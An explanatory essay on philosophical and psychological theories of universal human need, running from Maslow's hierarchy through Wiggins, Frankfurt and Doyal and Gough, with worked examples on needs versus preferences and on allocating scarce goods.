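# Theories of Universal Human Need, from Maslow to Doyal and Gough

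## What a theory of universal human need claims

A theory of universal human need sets out what every human being requires, whatever their culture or wants. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have proposed several since the 1940s. They disagree about which needs are universal, and they use the word "need" in different ways.

A man wants a cigarette. He also has a blocked artery in his heart and needs an operation. He does not want the operation because nobody has told him about the artery, and he might refuse it if somebody did, but he needs it either way.

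His wish for the cigarette is a preference, meaning something a person wants or would choose, whether or not it is good for them. A doctor would learn his preferences by asking him, and his needs by examining his heart. The political economist Ian Gough makes the same distinction in *Climate Change and Sustainable Welfare* (Gough 2014). A preference for Bowie over the Beatles depends on a person's beliefs and attitudes, while the need for clean water depends on human physiology and on the water. People can therefore need something they don't know about, as a diabetic who has never heard of insulin still needs it.

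Strictly, though, the man's underlying need is health. The operation is a satisfier, the term for any good, activity, relationship or institution that meets a need. No surgeon could have offered it in 1850, and a future drug might make it unnecessary, but his need for health would be the same in either case.

The cigarette example is more complicated if the man is addicted, because he cannot simply decide to stop wanting to smoke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* summarises the work of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who counts such a craving as a constrained sort of need because the addict suffers harm when he goes without. Even if Frankfurt is right, the craving rests on a desire that most people do not have, so it cannot be a universal need.

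### Needing something for something

Philosophers often write a statement of need as "A needs X in order to Y", where A is a person, X is the thing needed and Y is the end it serves. A need is instrumental if a person has it only because of a goal they happen to have. A tennis player needs a racket in order to play, for example, but no longer needs it if she gives up tennis. Instrumental needs can be real and still give nobody a reason to help, as when an arsonist needs a match.

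A basic need is something every person requires to avoid serious harm, whatever else they want. Avoiding serious harm is a fixed end, unlike playing tennis, which a person can give up. People get sick without food whatever goals they choose.

Theorists disagree about whether basic needs fit the formula. The political theorist Brian Barry argued that every statement of need is incomplete until someone specifies the end, and that all the interesting questions are therefore about ends. The philosopher David Wiggins replied that in basic cases the meaning of "need" already supplies the end. It would be odd, for example, to ask what a baby needs a clean nappy for. For Wiggins, avoiding harm is part of what it is to need something in this sense, rather than a further goal. The dispute bears on whether needs matter morally in their own right.

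One need can also give rise to another. The man needs an operation, so he needs a surgeon, and the surgeon needs a hospital with electricity. In *Conceptualising Human Needs and Wellbeing*, the development scholar Des Gasper (2007) gives a formula for this, drawn from Barry, Wiggins and others. A needs S if S is a necessary condition for A to achieve N, where N is either an agreed priority or itself necessary for one. In this example, the electricity matters only because health does. The formula is demanding because S must be necessary. If tablets would clear the artery just as well, the man needs treatment, and surgery is one way of providing it.

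All of this depends heavily on what "serious harm" means, and the theorists disagree about that. Gough means that a person is severely disabled in pursuing whatever they think worth pursuing, which is different from feeling anxious or unhappy. The political philosopher David Miller means being unable to live a minimally decent life in one's own society, so his standard varies from one society to another. Colton, in *To Have a Need*, accepts the link with harm as roughly right but argues that people also need whatever is required to reduce danger. That fits the man with the artery rather well, because he might have gone another twenty years without a heart attack, and most people would still say that he needed treatment.

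### Three senses of the word

In the mid-1990s Gasper took part in a British research project on needs and wants, alongside psychologists, economists, philosophers, sociologists and anthropologists. Most of them had been reading about needs for decades. At one workshop it became clear that each participant was switching between meanings of the word "need", almost from one sentence to the next. Gasper found the same habit in the literature and distinguished three senses of the word.

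A need can be a motive, a requisite or a claim. A motive is a want, drive or potential that explains what people do, whether or not it does them good. A requisite is a condition for reaching some end; if the end is avoiding harm, people fare badly without it. A need is a claim when its end ought to have priority, so the need gives other people a reason to act. Every claim is also a requisite, but many requisites, such as an arsonist's match, are not claims.

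Either a motive or a claim can exist without the other. The smoker's craving is a powerful motive, but nobody treats the end it serves, relief, as a priority; Gasper tentatively offers the addict as an example of this. The operation is a priority with no motive behind it. Hunger involves both, because it drives people towards something they require and others agree they should have. According to Gasper, much careless writing about needs assumes that all of them are like hunger. That would be true only if evolution or Providence had given people no useless drives and a drive for everything important. Some drives may be relics of prehistory that no longer serve any end.

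Writers confuse requisites with motives because both are matters of fact, and with claims because both rely on reasoning from ends to means. An author can therefore move from one sense of need to another without noticing, beginning with what people strive for and ending with what governments owe them.

### Four theories

In *A Theory of Human Motivation*, the American psychologist Abraham Maslow (1943) wrote mainly about motives. He drew mostly on clinical experience and asked what people want once they have enough to eat. He thought experiments with rats had misled psychologists on this question, because rats want little beyond the satisfaction of bodily drives. He also traced much mental illness to thwarted needs for love, which makes love a condition of health as well as something people pursue.

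The basic needs approach came out of development economics and treats needs mainly as claims. In June 1976, at a conference held by the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work and employment, delegations from 121 countries agreed that national plans should give priority to jobs and to a minimum of household goods and public services. The approach grew out of the complaint that post-war policy had pursued economic growth and paid little direct attention to the poor. *Basic Needs* (1978), a briefing from the Overseas Development Institute, a London research institute, described the approach as a set of priorities for action with no single coherent theory behind it.

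The Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef tried to supply a theory in *Human Scale Development* (1991), written largely with the sociologist Antonio Elizalde and the philosopher Martin Hopenhayn and first published in Spanish in 1986. *Human Scale Development* addresses a Latin America deep in foreign debt and argues that both state-led development and free-market monetarism had failed there. It treats needs mostly as conditions for faring well, and holds that going without any of them produces a "pathology" in a person or a whole society. But Max-Neef also calls needs a potential, something that engages and mobilises people, which makes them partly motives as well.

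The fourth theory comes from *A Theory of Human Need* (1991), in which Gough and the philosopher Len Doyal argued that all human beings need health and autonomy and have a right to the best achievable satisfaction of both. Doyal recalls in *Thinking about Human Need* that the book was partly a response to the relativism of many political activists in the 1970s and 1980s, which he thought had left them divided and without a standard for calling one society better than another. In Gasper's terms, the theory starts from requisites, the conditions for avoiding serious harm, and builds claims on them. Motives play almost no part in it. Gough rejects Maslow because people may desire what harms them and not desire what they require, as with the man outside the hospital.

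### What "universal" covers

A theory of universal human need claims only that people everywhere have the same underlying needs. The things that meet those needs, called satisfiers, can differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia introduces the worry that no single list could suit everybody by contrasting Bedouin tribespeople, who might say they need camels, pita bread, good copies of the Koran and swords, with young New Yorkers, who might say they need fast internet and a reliable subway. The usual reply is that the items on both lists are satisfiers. Camels and subway trains, for example, are both ways of getting about.

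Max-Neef counts even food and shelter as satisfiers, which serve the need for subsistence. Needs and satisfiers do not correspond one to one. A mother who breastfeeds her baby meets its needs for subsistence, protection, affection and identity at once, while a bottle given mechanically may meet only some of them. On this view, cultures differ in their choice of satisfiers rather than in their needs, and that choice is part of what defines a culture. Gough follows Max-Neef in separating needs from satisfiers, although *Manfred Max-Neef's Model of Human Needs Understood as a Practical Toolkit* points out that Max-Neef took the distinction from earlier writers.

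The distinction between needs and satisfiers has practical uses too. Gasper cites a study of humanitarian emergencies by James Darcy and Charles-Antoine Hofmann, who noticed how readily "these people need food" turns into "these people need food aid". Anyone who writes the second sentence in an assessment has already chosen the satisfier and, without saying so, ruled out giving people cash or work.

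A universal need is a standing need that everyone has, even when they don't lack the thing or feel the need for it. Everyone needs sleep, but only someone who has been awake all night needs it now. The philosopher Garrett Thomson calls the standing need dispositional and the pressing one occurrent. Few people have an occurrent need for heart surgery, but a theorist would call the standing need for health universal.

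The four theories differ in how far they claim that needs are universal. Max-Neef states without qualification that fundamental needs are the same in all cultures and all periods of history. Gough extends them to people not yet born, as long as the human genetic make-up does not change significantly. Maslow was far more guarded. He claimed only that his list came closer to what people have in common than their conscious desires do, not that it was "ultimate or universal for all cultures". The delegates of 1976 called basic needs "country-specific and dynamic". They thought every country should secure a minimum for its people, which allows the minimum to differ from country to country.

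### The relativist denial

A relativist about needs can point out that some people need camels and others need the subway, but this argument is weak once needs are distinguished from satisfiers, the things that meet them. A stronger relativist argument accepts that distinction and also accepts that people die without water, whatever their culture or beliefs.

Cultural relativism denies that "serious harm" has any fixed content beyond the failure to survive. On this view, people are harmed when their lives fall short of what is acceptable, and they learn what is acceptable from the society that brings them up. All four theories go beyond survival, adding needs such as self-esteem, participation or autonomy, which some societies prize and others regard with suspicion. Where people honour obedience to elders or to God, a daughter who does not choose her own path may not seem harmed, either to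 them or to herself. Doyal, who rejects the view, describes it as holding that there are only many different needs, each expressed within the discourse of a particular culture, and that this discourse sets the limits of what counts as real. If so, there is no culturally neutral standard for judging the daughter's life to be impaired.

On this view, there is also no fixed line between needs and preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions refrigeration, central heating, television and the internet, which people once considered wants and now widely describe as needs. For the relativist, a need is a desire that society has come to expect its members to satisfy, and it seems objective because everyone around shares the expectation.

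The theorist can try to avoid the relativist's objection by being more abstract, but this makes the theory less useful. Hardly anyone will dispute that people need whatever is necessary for a good life, but no health ministry could act on that statement. To be useful, the theory has to specify how much schooling people need, what sort of housing, and how much say in their own marriages. The relativist can then ask whose idea of a good life each detail came from.

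The idea of universal need also faces a political objection, much of which Doyal concedes. Self-proclaimed authorities have long used talk of need to justify their power over other people. If only experts can tell what people need, it seems to follow that experts should have the means to impose it. Doyal regards this as an abuse of a sound idea. The relativist thinks the idea amounts to this in practice, because telling people they need something they do not want sets one's own judgement above theirs, as a surgeon does with the man with the blocked artery and colonial officials did with the people they governed.

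## Why a need is thought to make a stronger claim than a preference

People asking for help tend to say that they need something, even when "want" would be accurate, because they expect the word to count for more. It usually does. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt observed in *Necessity and desire*, an essay from 1984, that claims of need arouse a stronger sense of obligation than claims of desire, and that listeners treat them as more urgent. Philosophers who think the listeners are right usually argue along these lines:

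1. People need some things whatever they happen to want.
2. Anyone who goes without these things suffers serious harm.
3. Serious harm to one person gives others a weightier reason to act than a frustrated desire does.
4. Meeting such needs therefore takes priority over satisfying preferences.

The first two lines describe people, but the third is a moral claim. Somebody could accept that a stranger will die without dialysis and still deny that this gives anyone else a reason to pay for it. Ralph Waldo Emerson came close to this view in 1841, when he answered a man who had told him of his obligation to the poor, "Are they my poor?" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Most writers on need assume that harm to strangers matters, and debate whether needs are connected to harm in the right way.

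### Wiggins on absolute needs

David Wiggins worked out the connection between needs and claims most fully, in "Claims of Need" (1985). Stephen McLeod's *Absolute Biological Needs* (2014) retells Wiggins's opening example. A man says he needs £200 to buy a suit. His friends can agree that the suit costs £200 and still tell him that he doesn't need the money, because he doesn't need the suit. If every need were instrumental, he could prove them wrong just by naming what he wants the suit for. But to answer their objection, he has to show that his life will be blighted without it, or something of the kind. Wiggins concludes that "need" has an absolute sense as well as an instrumental one.

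In his definition of the absolute sense, a person needs something if and only if they need it instrumentally, to avoid harm. This means that, given how the world actually is, they cannot avoid harm without it.

Colton explains what Wiggins means by "necessary". Wiggins considers every way the world could go on from a given moment, then excludes futures that break the laws of nature, are not economically or technologically realistic, or require people to act unacceptably. A person needs a thing if they have it in every remaining future in which they come to no harm, provided there is at least one such future. A barefoot man therefore needs money for shoes, even though he could steal a pair, because Wiggins excludes the futures in which he steals.

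Wiggins also grades needs by how much they matter. He considers how grave the harm would be if a need went unmet and, separately, how urgently someone must act to prevent that harm. A need is entrenched if no easy change in the person or their circumstances would remove it, and substitutable if something else would do instead. A man with a blocked artery has a grave and entrenched need for treatment, though perhaps not an urgent one. His need for surgery is substitutable if tablets would work. Wiggins reserves moral importance for "vital" needs, which are grave, entrenched and barely substitutable.

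Colton argues that Wiggins's definition of need gives wrong answers. Suppose a woman must turn a key by noon to stop a bomb from exploding, and the key is too far away to reach. She surely needs to turn it. To count this as a need, Wiggins has to include futures in which she somehow reaches it. But a future in which the bomb malfunctions is no harder to imagine, and in that future she is unharmed without the key, so by his definition she doesn't need to turn it. Or suppose she wakes at sunset in the desert in shorts and a T-shirt. She needs a campfire; she also needs warm clothes, or a dune buggy to drive out in. None of the three appears in every future in which she survives, so by Wiggins's definition she needs only "something that will keep you warm or take you to safety". The definition also counts too many things as needs. If she can get through tomorrow without pain only by skipping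 the dentist, it implies that she needs to skip the dentist.

On Colton's alternative, a person needs something if, without it, (i) their life would for some period be below a satisfactory level and worse than with it, and (ii) their life from now on would be worse in total. The campfire and the dune buggy both meet these conditions. Skipping the dentist fails the second because it would make the following months worse. For uncertain dangers, Colton uses expected values, which weight each possible outcome by its probability. Someone therefore needs to keep away from a bomb with a 70 percent chance of going off, even though they might walk past it unhurt.

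This is a better account of the ordinary word "need", but it makes the moral argument harder. Colton thinks the satisfactory level is probably a life that is going well, so a person with a headache needs ibuprofen in the same sense as a person with heart disease needs treatment. Such a need does not always outrank a luxury. Colton imagines a god who can turn somebody's good year into a blissful one by making a stranger's migraine last five minutes longer, and thinks that perhaps the god should do it.

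### Frankfurt's principle of precedence

Frankfurt's principle of precedence holds that when one person needs a thing and another wants it without needing it, meeting the need is morally preferable, other things being equal. The principle applies to competing claims to the same thing, and Frankfurt warned against reading it to mean that every need outweighs every desire. People often have good reason to give up something they need, even badly, for something they merely want.

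Even the modest version fails for many needs. A tennis player's need for a racket can hardly deserve more consideration than her wish to play, since the wish is the only reason she needs it. Frankfurt therefore sorted needs by their relation to desire. A free volitional need, such as the need for the racket, serves a desire that the person could choose not to have. A constrained volitional need serves a desire that the person cannot get rid of. A non-volitional need, such as a sick person's need for medicine, does not depend on desire. Frankfurt held that only constrained and non-volitional needs have special moral force, because going without what is needed harms the person only in those cases.

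### What the harm consists in

For Frankfurt, harm means becoming worse off than one was. He counts a chronic illness as a continuing harm even if it never gets worse, because the bad days add up.

Others specify which harms matter. Garrett Thomson, in *Needs* (1987), calls a need fundamental if a person who goes without the thing will unavoidably suffer serious harm, and he excludes any impairment from which the person would recover unaided, such as a headache. David Braybrooke, in *Meeting Needs* (1987), defines basic needs as whatever people must have to fill the social roles of citizen, parent, householder and worker. His list includes food, water and rest, but also companionship, education, recreation, sexual activity and not being continually frightened. David Miller's standard is a minimally decent life, which gives two tiers of need. Food is a basic need because nobody in any society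 can live decently without it, while literacy is a "societal" need wherever technology is advanced. Doyal and Gough are closer to Braybrooke, since they define serious harm as impaired participation in social life.

The strength of the argument for priority depends on which of these standards is used. If only death and lasting disability count as harm, almost everyone will agree that needs should come before preferences, but few things will count as needs. Braybrooke's list covers far more of what people care about, including recreation, but it is much less obvious that one person's need for recreation should come before something another person dearly wants.

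### Four hard cases

An addict's need for a dose depends on a desire, which seems to contradict the claim that important needs do not. Frankfurt counts it as a constrained need, but that is too permissive if the dose will ruin the addict's life. Colton's second test handles the case better. Someone who drinks to forget their sorrows may have a less bad evening, but they don't need the drink if it makes their life as a whole worse. Whether someone needs a drink then depends on the alternatives. Sudden withdrawal can kill a heavy drinker, so one who is far from any doctor may need a drink, while the same person in a hospital needs treatment.

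People can also fail to know what they need. McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi, in *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, hold that introspection can tell people what they desire but not what they need. Pain is only a symptom of need and can mislead. This supports the claim that needs are independent of wants but makes the claim harder to apply. Colton describes someone who drinks from one of two cups of water and then learns that one of them contained a deadly poison. If she drank from the clean cup, Colton says, an antidote would serve only her goal of improving her odds, so she does not need it in the weightier sense. That may be correct, but a doctor who cannot tell which cup she used should still give her the antidote, because in practice priority has to depend on the evidence of need.

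The ascetic who refuses food raises a different problem, because it is disputed whether he needs it. According to McLeod's *Two Philosophies of Needs* (2015), the philosopher Per-Erik Liss held that a man who intends to starve himself to death does not need food. McLeod gives the example of a hunger striker, whose protest makes sense only because he knows that he needs to eat. He still has the need even though he refuses to meet it. McLeod's view is more convincing, since it is hard to see what the striker would otherwise be sacrificing. But showing that he needs food does not show that anyone may force it on him. Frankfurt's principle does not help either, because it compares one person's need with another person's desire, and here both belong to the same man.

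The conclusion is hardest to defend for the needs that cost the most to meet. Braybrooke thought that meeting needs should be the primary goal of social policy. MacIntosh, in *The Mutual Limitation of Needs as Bases of Moral Entitlements*, says this causes trouble because the most pressing needs are for medical technology that keeps people alive, and meeting them threatens to use up the resources for every other need. A government that put graver needs strictly first could end up closing schools to pay for intensive care. MacIntosh suggests that the need to be kept alive is no different in kind from the need for things that serve one's projects, and that each person's legitimate needs limit what others may claim. This keeps the schools open but gives up much of what made needs special. A less drastic reply is that the weight of a need varies with the resources available and the burden that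 meeting it would place on others. On either view, step 4 of the argument can mean only that needs weigh more than preferences, not that they always override them.

### Is "need" just another word for avoiding harm?

Guy Fletcher, in *Needing and Necessity*, doubts that needs form a special class in the way Wiggins supposed. He starts from the linguist Angelika Kratzer's account of "must". The word means the same in "What goes up must come down" and "John must tell the truth", but the first sentence concerns the laws of nature and the second the requirements of morality. Fletcher argues that "needs" works the same way. "Hillary needs water" and "Hillary needs 2,383 delegates to win the nomination" both say that something is necessary by some standard. On this view, the word has no separate absolute sense, and "Blatter needs to be punished" can be a moral claim that has nothing to do with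 Blatter's welfare.

Fletcher argues against the view that the important needs are those that keep a person above some minimum. He describes Flourishing Felipe, who has an excellent life and then contracts an illness. Without a transplant, Felipe will have moderate pain for long periods, less enjoyment and less ability to pursue his projects, but he will survive and remain able to run his own life. He never falls below the minimum, yet he plainly needs the transplant. Counting only what prevents *serious* harm raises a similar problem, because it excludes whatever prevents a loss just short of serious. Fletcher finds it more plausible that people need whatever they must have to avoid harm of any size, but he argues that "need" then adds nothing to moral thinking that "harm" does not already supply.

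This is a problem for philosophers such as Soran Reader and Gillian Brock, who hold that need is a fundamental, irreducible moral concept. It is much less of a problem for the four-step argument, which relies on harm from the start. Felipe's case is a bigger problem for that argument because it suggests that needs range from grave to slight with no natural break. If so, the step from harm to priority is much stronger for some needs than for others.

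McLeod defends absolute needs without relying on the meaning of the word "need". A plant needs water although it has no goals. A newborn baby has needs before it can form any purposes, and it will never form any unless someone meets those needs. So some needs do not depend on goals. McLeod grants that every need may be a need *for* something, but this can be an outcome that nobody has in mind, such as staying alive. The argument seems decisive against the view that all needs come from people's aims. The plant example also shows that little follows morally from such a need, since nobody owes a plant water.

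McLeod and colleagues reverse Fletcher's order of explanation by explaining harm in terms of need. Roughly, an organism suffers harm when damage to its body or a bad environment impairs its capacity to meet its needs. As for the dandelion, they locate the moral importance of a need in the being that has it. In "A needs X in order to Y", they look to A for what makes the need matter (a child's thirst matters because the child matters), whereas Barry and Fletcher look to Y, the end.

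### The case for preferences

Economists usually judge policies by how far people get what they prefer, for two good reasons. They can observe preferences in what people buy, what they pay and what they give up, whereas somebody has to judge what would harm people. Relying on preferences also leaves each person in charge of what matters in their own life. Many utilitarian philosophers agree, and see no reason in principle to distinguish a need from a strong desire.

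Choices are poor evidence, though, when people lack money or information. A diabetic who cannot afford insulin does not buy any, so her need for it does not appear in the sales figures. Needs are also not always harder to observe, since clinicians can measure blood sugar and researchers can count calories. The economist's point about observation holds better for companionship or education, where someone has to decide how much is enough.

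The argument from choice leads to the charge of paternalism. If governments distribute goods by need, officials must decide what people need, and they may override what people want for themselves. The philosopher James Griffin gives the example of a group of scholars who can have either an extension to their library or exercise equipment. The equipment meets a need because it serves their health, while the library extension satisfies only an informed desire. Yet the scholars would rather have the extension, and it would be odd to insist on the equipment.

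One reply is that the idea of need does not require officials to decide alone. Braybrooke, like Doyal and Gough, wants the people in need to help settle what they need and how to provide it. The example is also weaker than it seems, because the scholars who would lose the gym are the same people who would gain the library, and nobody's health is in serious danger. If one of them needed dialysis and the rest wanted the library, their preference would seem a much weaker reason for choosing it. People may give up something they need for something they value more, but it does not follow that others may make that choice for them. Participation alone would not protect the scholar who needs dialysis, because her colleagues could outvote her.

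Amartya Sen has a further complaint, that talk of needs casts people as passive recipients, which led him to capabilities instead.

### Enough, and no substitutes

Needs also differ from preferences as textbook economics models them, where people prefer more of a good to less and enough of one good can make up for the loss of another. Needs are satiable, meaning that beyond some threshold more does not help. McLeod points out that a person needs to eat but also needs not to overeat. He contrasts this with John Rawls's "primary goods", such as income and liberty, which Rawls supposed people would always prefer to have more of. Needs are also non-substitutable, meaning that a surplus of one does not make up for a shortage of another. A second dinner is no use to someone without water. Satisfiers for the same need can replace each other, however, as rice can replace bread.

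Suppose an aid worker has five portions of rice, of 100 kilocalories each. Ruth and Paul both need 2,000 kilocalories a day. Ruth has 1,500 and Paul has 2,000. Ruth has been ill and has little appetite, so successive portions would give her 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 points of satisfaction. Paul loves rice and would get 10, 9, 8, 4 and 2.

| Rule | Ruth's portions | Paul's portions | Total satisfaction | Shortfall remaining |
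|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize total preference satisfaction | 2 | 3 | 13 + 27 = 40 | 300 kcal |
| Minimize need shortfall | 5 | 0 | 25 + 0 = 25 | 0 kcal |

To maximize satisfaction, the aid worker picks the five highest scores (10, 9, 8, 7 and 6). Three of these are Paul's, so his pleasure outweighs Ruth's hunger. Under the other rule, his pleasure does not count because he already has enough. Giving Ruth a concert ticket would not help either, because she would still be 300 kilocalories short however much she enjoyed it.

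A defender of preferences could fairly object that hungry people usually want food more than well-fed people do. If Ruth's portions were worth 20 points each, both rules would give her everything. The two rules lead to different results when illness or habit has dulled the wants of the person in need, or when economists measure wants by what people will pay and that person has no money.

Minimizing shortfall is also incomplete as a rule. Suppose Ines, who needs 2,000 kilocalories and has 1,000, replaces Paul. Ruth and Ines are now 1,500 short between them, and however the worker divides the 500, the total shortfall will be 1,000, so the rule gives no reason to prefer one division over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses dividing goods in proportion to each person's shortfall, which would give Ruth about 167 kilocalories and Ines about 333. Another worker might give Ines everything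 because she is worse off. Either way, the worker needs a principle of fairness in addition to the facts about need.

Unlike the need for calories, the need for health may have no point at which it is fully met, because medicine keeps producing treatments that prolong or improve life. People also routinely trade needs against luxuries. Colton mentions an airline passenger who accepts hours of tedium at the airport for a generous cash payment. The bargain is sensible because the money makes her better off overall, though she still spends a dull afternoon. Non-substitutability therefore means that such trades leave a particular kind of loss, which the compensation outweighs but does not remove, not that the trades are always wrong.

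### How laypeople rank needs

In *Winter is coming*, Bauer, Romann and colleagues (2023) asked German adults how much different needs matter. Participants read about four people who needed firewood for the winter. One needed it to avoid life-threatening illness (survival), and another to avoid feeling cold, which the community regarded as undignified (decency). A third had to bring wood to the community centre to join in social life (belonging). The fourth made art in a wood-heated studio (autonomy). Participants did not see the labels in brackets.

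In the first study, 100 people rated how much each person needed the wood, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (absolutely). The average rating was 6.83 for survival, 5.99 for decency, 4.05 for belonging and 3.30 for autonomy. Participants nearly all agreed about survival, which 92 of them gave the maximum rating, but they agreed much less about belonging and autonomy.

In the second study, 200 people each divided 1,000 logs between two people in a series of cases, knowing that there was enough to meet only one person's need in full. When survival competed with autonomy, the person at risk of illness received about 465 more logs than the artist, or roughly 730 against 270. When survival competed with decency, the gap was only about 167 logs. The answers were fairly consistent, in that the gaps between neighbouring needs mostly added up to the gaps between distant ones. Describing the wood as preventing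 something bad, rather than as making something good possible, made no overall difference.

Participants also took desert into account. In half the cases the two people had each chopped 500 logs; in the rest, one had chopped 200 and the other 800. When both needed wood to survive, participants gave the less productive person almost as much as the more productive one. They penalised low output more when both people needed the wood for belonging or for the studio.

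Participants compared needs with other needs, so neither study directly tests whether people put needs before preferences, though the case of the artist comes close. In Braybrooke's terms a heated studio is an "adventitious" need, one that a person has only because of a particular project, and a sceptic would call it a preference. If the sceptic is right, participants gave the need a large advantage but still left the preference more than a quarter of the wood, which looks more like Frankfurt's edge than strict priority. The low rating for autonomy is also weak evidence about autonomy in Doyal and Gough's sense, because an artist with a cold studio can still make informed choices about how to live.

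## Maslow's hierarchy and the idea that lower needs come first

Maslow listed five sets of needs and claimed that they come to motivate a person in a particular order. He published this theory in 1943 and expanded it in his book *Motivation and Personality* (1954). It was more a proposal than a report of findings. In 1943 Maslow complained of a "very serious lack of sound data" about motivation, and wrote that his theory's success would depend on research that nobody had yet done.

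### The five sets of needs

The physiological needs include food, water, sleep and sex. Maslow thought it useless to list them all, because the number depends on how finely one divides them. Hunger could count as one need, or as separate needs for salt, sugar, protein and calcium.

Maslow used "safety" to mean an orderly and predictable world as well as freedom from attack. He thought children showed this need most clearly. A child who falls ill from bad food may have nightmares for a day or two and want reassurance that he never wanted before. Most adults in a peaceful society feel safe enough that the need shows only in milder ways, such as a preference for secure jobs, savings accounts and insurance.

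The love needs cover friends, a partner, children and a place in a group, and people need to give affection as well as receive it. The esteem needs are desires for competence, achievement and independence, and for recognition from others. Maslow was unsure whether everybody wants independence. He thought people who had known real freedom would not give it up easily, but he did not know whether someone born into slavery would feel the lack of it.

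Maslow expected that even a person whose lower needs are met will often grow restless unless they are doing what they are fitted for. He called this last need self-actualization, a term he took from Kurt Goldstein, and defined it as the desire to become everything one is capable of becoming. One person might pursue it by painting, another through athletics, and another by being an ideal mother.

Maslow left freedom of speech, justice and honesty off the list because he saw them as preconditions for meeting the five needs. He also tentatively proposed a desire to know and understand, which textbooks often insert as an extra level below self-actualization. In *Self-Actualization Myths*, the psychologist William Compton (2018) calls this a mistake, because people are curious at every stage of their development and do not satisfy their curiosity before moving on.

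### How one need takes over

Prepotency is the power of an unmet lower need to override higher needs in motivating a person. Maslow illustrates it with a dangerously hungry man who dreams about food, remembers food and notices food. He uses his intelligence and habits to get it, and he forgets about poetry and new shoes. Even his idea of the future changes, so that he thinks of utopia as a place with plenty to eat and believes he would never want anything more if he were guaranteed meals for life.

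In Maslow's theory, a hungry man who has since eaten well for some time stops thinking about food and begins to worry about safety. When he feels safe, he notices that he has no friends or partner, and he may forget that he sneered at love when he was hungry. Gratification therefore matters as much as deprivation, because it releases him from one need and lets the next emerge.

Maslow holds that a satisfied need is no longer a need, because he is describing what motivates people. He writes that a well-fed man has hunger only in the sense that a full bottle has emptiness. The man still requires food, but this does not motivate him while he is full.

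For the same reason, prepotency does not determine which needs a government should meet first. A starving man may dismiss freedom as useless, but it doesn't follow that anyone may take it from him. Maslow did not draw that conclusion either. He warned that judging human goals by how people behave in extreme deprivation gives a lopsided picture, and he thought such emergencies were rare in most societies.

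### Partly met, all at once

In the 1943 paper, Maslow rejected the idea that people finish one level of need before starting another. The familiar pyramid suggests that they do, but Maslow never drew it, according to Scientific American's *What Does It Mean to Be Self-Actualized in the 21st Century?* He supposed, with figures he called arbitrary, that the average citizen has met 85 percent of their physiological needs, 70 percent of their safety needs, 50 percent for love, 40 percent for esteem and 10 percent for self-actualization. If people completed each level in turn, the figures would look more like 100, 100, 50, 0 and 0.

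New needs also emerge gradually. When a person has met only 10 percent of a lower need, the next need may not be noticeable at all, but once they have met 25 percent of the lower need, perhaps 5 percent of the next has emerged. The average citizen should therefore want love and esteem most. They have nearly enough food, so it hardly motivates them, and their need for self-actualization has barely emerged, even though it is 90 percent unmet.

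Maslow thought that researchers would usually observe the hierarchy as a pattern in which higher needs are less fully met. This pattern is weak evidence for prepotency, the idea that lower needs come first. In a country where food is cheap and prestige is scarce, people would be better fed than they are admired even if no need affected any other. To show prepotency, a researcher has to find that meeting one need changes how much people want the next.

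It is also hard to tell which need is behind a person's behavior, because most acts have several motives. People eat for comfort as well as from hunger. They have sex for physical release, but also to win affection or to feel powerful. Maslow thought one could in theory find all five needs in a single act.

### Weak instincts, and two kinds of motivation

In *Motivation and Personality*, Maslow called the basic needs "instinctoid", meaning instinct-like. He thought people inherit only the urges, such as the urge to be loved, and have to learn how to satisfy them, whereas a bird inherits both the urge to build a nest and the way to build it. He also thought these human urges are weak, so habit, fear or a hostile culture can suppress them.

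Maslow needed the idea that basic needs are inherited to connect what people want with what is good for them. In 1943 he had compared a lack of love to a lack of vitamins, and argued that a person whose basic needs are thwarted is sick in much the same sense as a person with scurvy. If the needs are inherited, he can explain why going without love should harm people everywhere. But he also held that the inherited urges are weak, which makes his view harder to refute. If people in some society show no desire for esteem, a defender can answer that their upbringing has suppressed it. The defender then has to show that these people are worse off as a result, because otherwise there is no reason to believe they ever had the need.

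Maslow also came to separate deficiency needs from growth needs. The deficiency needs are the lower four sets, which people can satisfy only with things from outside themselves. In *Self-Actualizing People*, Maslow compares them to a tree's need for sunshine and water. Growth motivation remains when a person lacks none of these things. He thought that such people work and develop because it is in their nature, not to gain something they lack. A meal ends hunger for a while, but finishing a picture does not usually end a painter's wish to paint. The rule that a satisfied need stops motivating therefore holds only for the deficiency needs, and self-actualization has no obvious point at which it counts as met.

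### What would have to be true

The theory contains at least four claims that researchers can test separately:

1. People have five distinct sets of needs.
2. Going without something makes the need for it dominate, and when people lack several things at once, the lowest unmet need dominates.
3. Meeting that need activates the next one up.
4. Meeting higher needs brings deeper well-being than meeting lower ones.

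Maslow's hierarchy requires that people's desires sort into distinct sets, because otherwise there would be nothing to put in order. The number of sets could be different from five. If love and esteem turned out to be one need, for example, he could have kept the order with four sets.

People are often preoccupied with what they lack. A rich widower, for example, may think of little but his loneliness, and a theorist who put all needs on one level would expect this as much as Maslow would. Maslow's hierarchy also implies that hunger should weaken the desire for company much more than loneliness weakens the desire for food. If careful studies found no such difference, or found that hungry people want love and respect as much as fed people do, the hierarchy would be false, though its list of needs might still be a good one.

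Testing whether meeting one need activates the next requires following the same people over time. Researchers might, for example, give a steady income to some hungry families but not others, and see whether the families who received it came to care more about safety and company than the rest did. Finding that prosperous people care more about self-expression than poor people would not be enough, because schooling or culture could explain the difference. Compton, who defends Maslow, accepts that the best-known review of such research found only partial support for the order.

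Maslow later gave up part of this claim. In work that Compton quotes, he wrote that growth motivation does not automatically follow when people have satisfied their basic needs. Satisfying the lower needs might then be necessary for self-actualization but not sufficient.

In *Motivation and Personality*, Maslow wrote that satisfying higher needs brings more profound happiness and serenity. He could have been wrong about this but right about the order in which people pursue their needs. People might pursue esteem as soon as they feel loved, yet be no happier when they get it. His account of motivation would still hold, but there would be one less reason to rank some needs above others.

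### The exceptions

Maslow said that the order was "not nearly as rigid" as he had made it sound, and he listed seven exceptions. The most common is that some people put self-esteem before love. He argued that most of these people were really seeking love, because they believed others would love them only if they seemed strong. Some innately creative people make art even though their lower needs are unmet. Some people lose their higher needs permanently. Someone who has been unemployed for years may want nothing more than enough food, and he thought that "psychopathic" personalities had received so little love as babies that they no longer wanted it.

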